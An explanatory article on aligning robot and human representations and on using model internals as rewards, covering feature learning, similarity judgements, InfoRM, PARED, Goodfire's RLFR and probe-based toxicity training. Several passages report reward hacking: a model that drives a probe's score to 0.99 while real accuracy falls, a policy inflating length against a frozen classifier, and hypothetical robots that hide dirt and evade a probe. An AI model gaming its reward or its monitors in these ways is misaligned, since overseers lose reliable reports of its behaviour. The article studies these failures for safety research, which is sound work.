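Feedback cannot tie a system's goal to a concept the system does not represent. In ordinary reward learning, a robot has to learn from the same ratings both which features matter and how much each one matters, so it can easily mistake a feature that merely accompanied what the person liked for the thing they liked. An alternative is to teach the robot the person's features first, then use ratings only to learn how to combine them.

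### When the person and the robot use different features

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem formally. A person and a robot receive different observations of the same events, $o_H$ and $o_R$. The person condenses theirs into a representation $\phi_H(o_H)$ and judges the outcome by a reward $r_H(\phi_H(o_H))$. The robot fits its own function, $r_\theta(\phi_R(o_R))$, to those judgements as if the person had based them on $\phi_R$. If $\phi_R$ lacks something that $\phi_H$ contains, the fitted reward attributes its effect on the judgements to whatever the robot does represent.

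Suppose $f$ is how clear the floor is and $p$ is how well the robot has preserved the order of the owner's papers, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The owner's reward is $f + 2p$, but the robot represents only $f$. In the training houses, careful jobs leave the floor and papers in good shape and hurried jobs leave both in a mess, so $f$ and $p$ are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.8. For simplicity, assume the owner reports exact scores and the robot fits a single weight by least squares. Each extra unit of $f$ comes with 0.8 units of $p$ on average, so the robot learns a weight of $1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. If the correlation later changes to $\rho$, the robot's average squared error is $6.56 - 6.4\rho$.

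| Correlation between floor and papers | What a unit of $f$ is worth to the owner, on average | Robot's weight on $f$ | Robot's error | Error of giving every room the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (training) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.44 | 8.20 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 6.56 | 5.00 |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 11.68 | 1.80 |

The last row could describe a house where the papers lie on the floor, so clearing the floor usually scrambles them. A clearer floor now makes the owner worse off on average, but the robot still tries to clear it.

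A robot that represented both features would learn the weights 1 and 2 from the same training houses and make no error in any of them. It would still need some jobs in which the floor and the papers differ, because with a correlation of exactly 1, any two weights that add up to 3 would fit. Similarly, "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit the training levels in CoinRun.

Bobu and colleagues measure how well a robot's representation matches a person's by

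$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s}\big\|F^\top\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\big\|^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R),$$

where the sum runs over sequences of states and $F$ is a matrix. The first term is small in size if a simple linear map recovers the person's features from the robot's. The second penalises a representation for each number it uses, since irrelevant numbers invite accidental correlations. Raw camera data may contain everything the person cares about, but it scores badly because it is huge and no simple map extracts the features. From a review of over 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structured representations align better with people's but take more human effort to build.

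The target in this formula is the person's representation of their own observations. A rater who sees only a photograph of a room won't see dirt behind the sofa and will represent the room as clean. A robot with a perfect score would copy that mistake. Matching the person's representation can therefore teach the robot concepts it lacks, but not facts the person didn't observe.

### Teaching features separately

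Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, had people teach a robot arm one feature at a time. To teach "close to the laptop", a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance is comfortable. The feature should decrease at every step of this movement, called a feature trace. A trace of 31 recorded positions, about the average in their experiments, contains 465 pairs of positions in a known order. A small network learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, but here a higher score means that a position expresses the feature more strongly, not that it is better. Another loss term encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Once the robot has learned its features, the person demonstrates the task or pushes the arm to correct it, and the robot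 only has to learn one weight per feature.

Experts taught some simple features well with four traces, while a feature for passing between two objects took many more. The researchers then asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. The resulting features were much closer in accuracy to the experts' features than to an untrained network.

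When a novice taught the robot the only feature it lacked, the learned reward was more accurate than one a deep network learned directly from expert demonstrations. When novices taught every feature, there was no reliable advantage. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, since they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse while the network used expert data from a real arm. Still, the result suggests that errors in separate features add up. The researchers also told participants which features to teach, and expect an abstract feature such as comfort to be hard to express as a movement.

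Another option is to learn the missing feature from ordinary comparisons, so the person doesn't have to do anything new. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) started with four hand-written features for driving: lane position, speed, heading and collision avoidance. It added a fifth, computed by a small neural network. Each of 15 drivers compared 100 pairs of simulated manoeuvres. The method used these comparisons first to set the weights of the known features, then to train the network and adjust all the weights together. On 75 further pairs, the extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

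A feature learned this way has no name, and it may combine several properties. For one driver, the network's output depended on heading, lane position and distance from the other car. Its output was also the same whether the driver was ahead of the other car or behind it, because its input contained only the distance between them. The other car moved identically in every comparison, including the test, so the experiment does not show how well these features would work on a road where the correlations in the training data don't hold.

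### Learning features from judgements of similarity

People often cannot list the features they use. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) learns these features by showing a person three robot movements and asking which two are most similar. Two movements should seem similar if they match in every way that matters to the person, even if they differ in other ways.

A network $\phi$ turns each movement into a list of numbers, and $d$ is the squared distance between two lists. If the person pairs $A$ with $B$ and leaves out $C$, training lowers

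$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\,0\big),$$

which is zero once $A$ and $B$ are closer to each other than to $C$ by a margin of $\alpha$. Suppose the cleaning robot represents each job by two numbers, one for whether the floor is clean and one for whether the lamp is on. Job $A$ is (1, 1), $B$ is (1, 0) and $C$ is (0, 1). With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 1. Halving the lamp's number reduces it to 0.25, and removing the lamp altogether reduces it to 0. The person never said that lamps were irrelevant, or even that clean floors were good.

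In simulation, features learned from 1,000 similarity judgements led to more accurate rewards than any alternative tested. With only 100 judgements, the method had no advantage in the more complex of the two environments. Learning features from preferences was often worse than using an untrained network, probably because the features reflected chance patterns in the particular preferences in the data.

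Ten people then each gave 100 similarity judgements about a simulated arm, followed by 100 preferences. The resulting features predicted the two true features about twice as well as an untrained network did. They also improved predictions of people's preferences, even for a person whose similarity judgements the researchers had left out of training. But the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to weigh one feature against the other when judging similarity, so their answers may have reflected their preferences. The researchers had also explained both features beforehand, so the study does not show that similarity judgements can reveal features nobody has named.

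*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also learns features before rewards, using data from a whole population. It trains one encoder on behaviour from all users, freezes it, and then fits a separate reward for each group of similar users, because an individual user supplies too few labels to learn everything from scratch.

Freezing features early is risky if people judge similarity from an incomplete view. A rater comparing photographs would call a clean room and a room with dirt behind the sofa almost identical, so training would push their representations together. If someone later looked behind the sofa and complained, reweighting the features could not fix the reward, because the frozen features would no longer distinguish the two rooms. Ordinary RLHF would make the same mistake at first but could still learn from the complaint.

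### Whether human-like representations help with values

These robot experiments mostly concern physical features such as distance from a table. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied moral features in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They reason that a learner judges a new action by its similarity to actions it already knows. In the simplest version of their model, the learner knows one action of value $y$ and predicts a value of $ky$ for a new action, where $k$ is the similarity between the two actions, from 0 to 1. Suppose the owner rates throwing away a letter at −2. A robot that rates throwing away a receipt as 0.9 similar predicts −1.8 and leaves the receipt alone. A robot that rates it as 0.1 similar predicts −0.2 and may have to throw away several receipts before it learns not to.

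The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty, with 20 people per quality. The researchers also obtained similarity scores from 20 language models. A simple learning program then used one model's scores to generalise from rewards based on the human ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose among ten actions from a set of 25. Afterwards, it chose among the 25 actions it had not tried, without further learning. An action counted as bad if its rating was below 50.

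The models' similarity scores correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.06 to 0.40. Learning programs that used more human-like scores generally did better on the untried actions. For morality, the scores' similarity to people's had a correlation of 0.63 with average reward and −0.69 with the number of bad actions. Among the other qualities, the direction reversed only for difficulty.

The results during learning were less clear. Programs with more human-like scores still tended to earn higher reward, but for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty they also tended to take slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that these programs chose more actions just below the cutoff and far fewer terrible ones. That may well be safer, but the number of bad actions alone does not support the claim that human-like representations make learning safer.

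A correlation across language models cannot establish the cause, because a model that understands English better might produce similarity scores that are both more human-like and more useful. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for correlations as small as 0.13. Twenty models could not produce p-values that low, so the tests must have counted the many runs of each model separately.

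Two further experiments changed the similarity scores directly. In the first, which used simulated values, the researchers replaced some of the information behind the scores with random numbers. Across more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learning program, rewards fell and immoral actions rose as the scores got worse. But the uncorrupted scores came straight from the moral values that the program had to learn, so this shows only that corrupting very informative scores hurts performance. In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers gradually mixed human similarity ratings into each language model's scores, and performance improved for every model on every measure.

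This is good evidence that the human ratings caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part of them was useful. People may call two actions similar partly because both are wrong, in which case the ratings already contain some of the moral judgements that the program is trying to learn. A control experiment compared the human ratings with scores based on the number of characters in each description. On untried actions, the program took about 18 bad actions with the human ratings and 438 with the character counts. This shows that not just any similarity score would work, but a good non-human representation would have been a harder test.

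The effect nearly disappeared when nine chat models chose actions themselves from the written descriptions. Across these models, alignment with human similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral actions. Most of them averaged less than one immoral action, so they had little room to improve. Human-like similarity may matter more for systems that start with little moral knowledge than for chat models already trained extensively on human preferences.

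### Changing what a vision model treats as similar

Collecting similarity judgements for every task would be expensive. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to extend a limited number of judgements to a large collection of images. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in November that *Nature* had published the work.

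The researchers start with an existing vision model and learn a simple transformation of its representations that predicts which of three pictures people will pick as the odd one out. This transformed model, the teacher, sorts a large collection of photographs into clusters, which the researchers use to assemble new sets of three. For each set, the teacher gives the probability that each picture is the odd one out, in place of a human answer. Finally, the researchers fine-tune other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities.

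Vision models represent closely related things, such as breeds of dog, fairly well, but they often miss broader relations. Fine-tuning aimed to correct this. One model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar colour, texture or background. After fine-tuning, it placed the lizards near other animals.

To test different levels of abstraction, the researchers collected a new set of human judgements. For pictures from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority human choice 36–57% of the time (guessing would give 33%), and the fine-tuned models matched it 66–69% of the time. This is higher than the 62% rate at which people agreed with each other, which is possible because a majority choice is less noisy than one person's. For fine distinctions within a category, most models' agreement with the majority rose from 46–58% to 59–63%. Most models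 could already tell which pictures crossed a category boundary, so there was less room for improvement on that task.

The new representations also made it easier to learn from few labels. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Reward learning from human feedback has to work with few labels because ratings are scarce. However, these tests used fixed sets of images with correct labels, and no agent searched for images that would exploit the new features. Image classifiers have previously looked robust on fixed tests, then failed when researchers attacked them properly.

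### Compressing what a reward model can use

Reward models for language models usually start from a large network with thousands of activations per answer, any of which might affect the score by accident. *InfoRM* (2024) uses an information bottleneck to try to remove the ones that are irrelevant to preferences. This method keeps information that is useful for a prediction and penalises the rest.

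An encoder turns each answer $y$ into a probability distribution $p(S \mid y)$ over a short list of numbers $S$. The reward model draws a sample $s$ from it and computes the score $g(s)$. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, training maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_c) - g(s_r)\big) - \beta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S \mid y_c)\,\|\,\psi\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S \mid y_r)\,\|\,\psi\big)\Big].$$

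The first term is the usual reward for predicting the human choice. The other terms penalise the encoder for moving away from $\psi$, a distribution that is the same for all answers. For example, if $\psi$ is a standard normal distribution, shifting the mean of one number by 2 without changing its variance adds a penalty of $2\beta$. The encoder should make this shift only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. *InfoRM* also used the compressed representation to build a detector for overoptimisation, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) develops both ideas further with the same objective.

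Compression could prevent errors like the one in which a reward model overvalued dark rooms. If lighting never helps predict which job a rater prefers, the compression penalty tends to make the encoder discard it, and the score can then no longer depend on it. The penalty applies only to the training data, though, so the encoder could still map an unusual answer to a point in the compressed space where the score is high.

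Compression also cannot distinguish a detail that people don't care about from one that the comparisons never tested. If the owner's papers are in order after every training job, recording their state takes up space without improving predictions. The best compressed model would therefore leave out the papers, as it does the lamp, even if the owner cares more about the papers than about the floor. "The room is clean" and "the photograph looks clean" can each fit into a single bit, so if they predict the ratings equally well, compression gives no reason to prefer the first.

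### Rewards with a few named features

A designer can instead choose the features by hand, which at least shows what the reward leaves out. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) presents such a method, PARED, which describes each answer with just eight numbers. Two are a language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, one is length, and the rest describe the topic.

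PARED learns from examples of good answers, without comparisons. A classifier is trained to distinguish these examples from the policy's own answers, using 44 weights: one for each of the eight numbers, their squares and the products of each pair. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the answer is one of the examples. As the policy improves, PARED retrains the classifier on the policy's latest answers.

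Despite the paper's title, the examples came from GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers for adults or children. The researchers first fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate them. Another AI model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%, whereas training the fine-tuned model to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings directly lowered it to 73.8%. For this model, learning how the features combine in good answers therefore seemed better than maximising two of them, but the opposite was true for a second model family, where direct maximisation reached 75.9% and PARED 61.8%.

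The named features made one failure easy to diagnose. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it, the imitator's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480. The classifier had learned positive weights for length and its square. If we ignore the products with other features, an increase this large multiplies the classifier's estimated odds that an answer is a good example by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. The imitator's answers eventually outscored the real examples in most cases. Retraining the classifier as the imitator changed kept the average length near 648 tokens.

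The researchers also repeated the training without the length feature. The table shows how often the judge preferred each result to the original model.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Seven, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Original | Eight, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Imitator | Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
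| Imitator | Eight, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Including length never improved results by more than about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and with a frozen classifier it made the imitator 26 points worse. Fewer features were clearly safer in this case. But the judge was a single AI model, which may have given little weight to length itself. The experiment does not show what happens when the omitted feature is something people value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies gives reason to expect losses in that case.

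In the example of the owner's papers, adding a flawed feature helps under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can cancel the benefit. When papers are on the floor, the robot can sweep everything up ($f = 1$, $p = -1$), for a true value of −1, or work around the papers ($f = 0.5$, $p = 1$), for a true value of 2.5. A robot that represents only the floor sweeps everything up. Suppose it also has a paper detector, with the correct weight of 2, that mistakes a neat stack of blank sheets for the owner's papers. If the robot considers only those two options, it works around the papers and achieves a true value of 2.5. If it searches harder, it may find that it can throw the papers away, clear the floor and leave blank sheets on the desk. Its learned reward is then 3, but the true value is −1 or lower.

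The number of features is also a poor measure of how many errors a policy can exploit. PARED's helpfulness score is one number, but it comes from a language model with 27 billion parameters, and a policy could exploit any of that model's mistakes. The same concern applies to rewards that use probes to read features from a model's activations. A short list of named features makes it easier to see what a reward depends on, but each feature still needs testing against a policy trained to raise it.

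Designers need not fix the list of features in advance. The robot arm that learned from feature traces could also detect when a feature was missing. When a person pushed the arm, with force $a_H$, the robot calculated the smallest push $a_H^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence in those features was proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2 - \|a_H^*\|^2}.$$

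Suppose a robot's only feature is height above the table, and someone shoves its arm sideways to keep it away from a laptop. The shove barely changes the height, so a much gentler push would have had the same effect on that feature. Bobu and colleagues treat the extra effort as a sign that the person cares about something else, and the robot asks the person for traces to teach it the missing feature. The reward can therefore start with few features and gain more when people object to the results, although this works only for problems that people notice.

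## Using a model's internal features as the training signal

The cleaning robot may have information that its rater lacks. If its dust sensor passes over a lump in the rug, its activations may encode that there is dirt underneath, even though the photograph looks tidy. A probe that reads this from the activations could lower the robot's score. The probe is a simple version of the reporter in the diamond example and, like the reporter, it must learn from cases where someone knows the right answer.

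### Three ways to train on a feature

Let $h$ be a network's activations for some text or behaviour $y$. A simple probe estimates the probability that they express a concept:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is a direction in the activation space and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the concept is something unwanted, such as toxic language.

Developers can add the probe's output to the ordinary training loss $L$ and backpropagate through the probe. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each of the network's multipliers $\theta$ would affect the loss. The total loss is

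$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, p(h_\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The activations $h_\theta$ depend on the multipliers, so the calculation shows exactly how to move them away from $w$. Moving them lowers the penalty whether or not the behaviour improves.

Alternatively, developers can turn the probe's output into a reward. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

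$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,1 - p(h_0(y))\,\big],$$

or the average of $p$ itself if the concept is something they want. Here $h_0(y)$ is the activations of a frozen copy of the model as it reads $y$. Since the copy never changes, the policy can raise its score only by producing different text. Training also gets much less information this way, because each text receives a single number with no indication of how to raise it.

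The remaining option is to ablate the concept, which means removing it from the activations while the model trains. If $w$ has length 1, this replaces $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot w = 2$, and subtracting $2w$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $w$. Developers stop removing the direction once training ends, hoping the model has learned its task without relying on that concept.

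### Rewarding a model for fixing its own errors

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, developed a reward method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (February 2026) applied it to hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as facts. Checking a claim usually takes a web search, which is slow and expensive when training involves millions of answers. But earlier research had found that a model's activations often contain information about whether its claims are true, even when its answers don't reflect it.

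Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, suggests some reasons why a model might not use this information. Models also write fiction, so a model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the part of the network that checks facts may have little influence on the part that states them.

The researchers began by collecting labels. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly available Google model with 12 billion parameters, wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 5 million claims and checked them with web searches. It found support for 65%, judged 23% unsupported, and had too little information to decide on the rest. Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions.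 Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, but 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

These labels were used to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has succeeded.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer and the probes flag any claim with at least a 70% estimated chance of being false. The researchers sample from the flagged claims, and the policy writes 32 possible responses to each sampled claim. The reward for a correction is roughly its estimated probability of success. The reward for a retraction is 0.65 times its estimated probability of success, minus an adjustment that grows if retractions exceed 40% of responses. Ignoring the adjustment, a retraction with a 90% chance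 of success gets a reward of 0.585, so a correction gets a higher reward only if its chance of success is above 58.5%. The reward therefore favors correcting a claim when the correction is likely enough to succeed and retracting it otherwise.

The original Gemma also checks each response and withholds the reward if it is vague. Garbled responses receive a small penalty, and responses that maintain a flagged claim receive no reward. Training lasted 360 steps.

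The reward comes from probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. Goodfire explains that the policy then learns to write text that scores well, since changing its own activations cannot affect the score.

### Where the 58% came from

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions, comes from combining training with extra steps that run while the model is answering. The probes flag a claim, the trained model writes 32 responses, and the reward probes help choose one. The system inserts that response into the answer, and the model continues from there. The table breaks the result down, using averages over three random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices).

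| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Responses placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Resolved errors subtracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points are a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 points arise because, after a correction near the start of an answer, the model avoids building on the mistake and may also become more careful. The last 13 points come from about 3.1 resolved errors per answer, minus 0.9 true claims that the model wrongly withdrew or changed.

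Much of this improvement did not require rewards. According to Goodfire, placing responses in the answer produced a 24.9% reduction with the untrained model. Counting the errors it resolved, the untrained model with the same probes achieved a total reduction of about 31%. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma to imitate graded responses, without reinforcement learning, and achieved a 39.4% reduction in a single run. The feature rewards did help, but using the probes as monitors could achieve roughly half of the full reported reduction.

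The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its improvement did not come from saying less, although inserting responses lowered the count to about 59. The model's scores on standard tests changed little, and the largest drop was 2 points on a test of general knowledge.

The reward taught the model to abandon almost every true claim that the probes wrongly flag, which is about one claim per answer. The untrained model maintained almost 40% of these claims. One would expect this change from a reward that gives nothing for maintaining a claim. The 58% figure already counts each wrongly abandoned claim as a new error, but the behavior could matter more where false alarms are common.

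About 3% of answers also went badly off course. In one, the model fixed an error about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* but later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### How accurate and how cheap the probes were

The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a random false claim above a random true one. Guessing would give 50%. In actual use, the probe worked with claims located by another probe and with the trained model's activations. Under these conditions, 85–88% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56–61% of all false claims. The system cannot correct errors it does not flag, so these misses limit how many it can correct.

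The probes were more useful for choosing among responses than the model's own ratings. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim and compared the two methods. Choosing with the help of the probes resolved 34% of the correctly flagged errors, while choosing by Gemma's written ratings, from 1 to 10, resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training a policy on such ratings made it hallucinate more.

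Computing RLFR's rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade every response would have cost $344,064, counting only search fees of 3.5 cents for each of 32,768 responses per step. This 90-fold difference leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. If each request cost 3.5 cents, the labelling cost very roughly $60,000, which would make RLFR five to six times cheaper for a single run. The saving grows if developers reuse the probes.

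Gemini both labeled the data for the probes and graded the final evaluation, using largely the same instructions and search tools. The 58% therefore measures a fall in claims that Gemini grades as false. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will tend to learn that mistake, and the evaluation will count it as success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes gross errors less likely, but an independent grader would provide a better test.

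### Training against toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried both a preference method and backpropagation through a probe. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, and prompted it to reply to toxic internet comments. They trained each probe on 500 replies labelled by an existing toxicity classifier.

In the preference method, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply that the probe scored as least toxic became the preferred one, and the most toxic became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The probe's scores were based on the model's activations before training, so the method resembles reading activations from a frozen copy.

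The other method trained the model on the toxic comments themselves. This would normally make the model more toxic, so a penalty backpropagated through the probe was meant to limit the increase.

| Training | Toxic replies before | Toxic replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by the output classifier | 23% | 11% |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 23% | 14% |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 23% | 15% |
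| Toxic comments, no penalty | 22% | 38% |
| Toxic comments, penalty through one or ten probes | 22% | 35% |

The preference method clearly had some effect, though choosing pairs with the output classifier worked at least as well. That is unsurprising, because toxicity is visible in the text and the same classifier judged the results. The penalty had very little effect. With only 100 test comments, the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. In a separate comparison, making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger didn't consistently improve the results. But the two methods started from different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that backpropagation caused the weaker result.

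Wehner and Fritz also tested whether probes could still detect toxicity after training. Newly trained probes had an AUC of 0.926 after preference training with one probe, 0.992 after training with ten probes, and 0.770 after training with the output classifier. They suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to keep the feature that the probe reads. Part of the gap may exist simply because the least toxic model also produces the fewest toxic replies for training and testing a new probe. Each condition had only one training run, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy.

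### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning is meant to control what a model generalises from its training data without changing the data. In Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment, ablation eliminated misaligned answers but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its data, so it did not selectively block the broader generalisation.

Whether such a separation is possible depends on what the model needs to represent to predict the data. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, gives an example in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model trained on correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Removing the pirate direction from each training update fails because the model can't predict the text well without that style, so it learns another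 way to represent it. McGrath calls the general principle "not fighting backprop".

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. An intervention has to be extremely robust if a model can do well in training only by getting around it, but if the model has another way to do well, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution less attractive than the alternative. Nanda says he found this to be somewhat true in his work on concept ablation fine-tuning.

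For the cleaning robot, ablation could help in rooms where "the room is clean" and "the photograph looks clean" fit the ratings equally well. Removing the features for photographs would leave the intended goal, which fits the ratings just as well. But if raters also approve rooms with dirt behind the sofa, their ratings favour the goal of making the photograph look clean, and ablation would have to counteract the training data. The method therefore addresses ambiguous feedback better than mistaken feedback. It also requires developers to identify the unwanted concept beforehand.

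### An accurate probe that failed as a reward

In June 2026, two Stanford students got a much worse result than Goodfire's from rewarding a probe (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). Their paper, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, studied arithmetic puzzles in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 62 from 97, 11 and 46 with $97 - 46 + 11$. A program gives each answer 1 point if it is correct, 0.1 if it is readable but wrong, and 0 otherwise.

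They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using the program's scores as the reward. A linear probe then used the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe's AUC on new puzzles was 0.982, higher than that of Goodfire's probe for false claims.

The probe worked well as long as it only selected answers. When the model wrote 16 solutions to each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model further with the probe's score as the only reward.

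| Training step | Average probe score | Average score from the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

No problem was visible in the first 20 steps. By the end, the probe rated nearly every answer as correct, but the program's average score had fallen by 0.25. In another run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the program's score fell almost immediately. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of overoptimisation with ordinary reward models as the proxy, whereas here the proxy was a probe. Models can learn to score well on a probe without changing in the way developers intended.

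The probe's high AUC provided no protection because it was measured on answers the model wrote before training on the probe. For the same reason, the reward model's small average error was no guarantee in the earlier dark-rooms example. The model also seems not to have used the probe's direction to find answers. Before the model trained on the probe, adding that direction to the activations affected the model's accuracy no more than adding a random one.

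Several differences might explain why RLFR did not collapse in the same way. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also read a reference copy, but they replaced the copy with the latest version of the model each round, so training could affect the activations that determined later scores. Their reward came entirely from a linear probe. Goodfire used more complex probes, trained them on hundreds of thousands of graded responses and added checks on the text. Goodfire's model was also 24 times larger. No experiment has tested these factors separately, so it is too early to credit the frozen copy alone.

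Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried multiplying the probe's score by the program's. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, and accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy also did not collapse when the probe only chose which four of eight solutions to learn from and the program still set the reward. Both methods gave slightly higher accuracy than training on the program's score alone, but the gains were not statistically significant under the stricter analysis. Both also require a reliable way to check answers, which developers lack when they most need an internal signal.

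The 2026 robotics paper *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* likewise found that features associated with success do not necessarily make a useful reward. Selecting robot actions by internal features gave much higher scores on those features than random selection, but did not improve the robot's success.

### Should developers keep internals for testing?

Some critics think developers should not train on a model's internals at all, even if the immediate results are good. *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats a common warning that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually makes the technique worse. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique". They argue that developers need some measure of alignment that training has not influenced. A model may behave well for the wrong reasons, and its internals are one of the few other places to check. If developers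 have trained on those internals, a result that shows no problems is much harder to interpret.

Nanda replies that all training optimises some proxy for what people want. Developers already train on behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to allow that but forbid training on internals. Some goals may be much easier to specify with internals, for example that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He also questions how much developers would lose, since he does not yet trust any lie detector based on internals. He thinks researchers should find out whether the technique is safe for the most advanced models, and doesn't claim that it is.

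A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 30% of training runs produce robots that hide dirt. A probe flags 90% of these robots and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Developers can either discard every robot the probe flags or train on the probe. Assume training on the probe stops half of the dirt-hiding robots from hiding dirt but makes the probe useless as a test.

| Use of the probe | Bad robots among those that remain |
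|---|---|
| Test only | 4.5% |
| Training only | 15% |
| Training, then a new test that is equally accurate | 1.9% |
| Training, then a new test that catches only 30% of bad robots | 12.1% |

With these numbers, keeping the probe as a test is much better than only training on it, although it means discarding a third of the robots. But if training fixed 90% of the bad robots, only 3% would be bad even without a test. The best result comes from training on one measure and testing with another, provided the second still works.

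McGrath proposes that developers train with interpretability tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and test with tools that need more. The testing tools could include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a network at length. The two sets of tools would have to fail in different ways, but McGrath acknowledges that they may share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which would make them less independent. He describes the proposal as hypothetical and says it needs extensive testing before anyone uses it on a frontier model.

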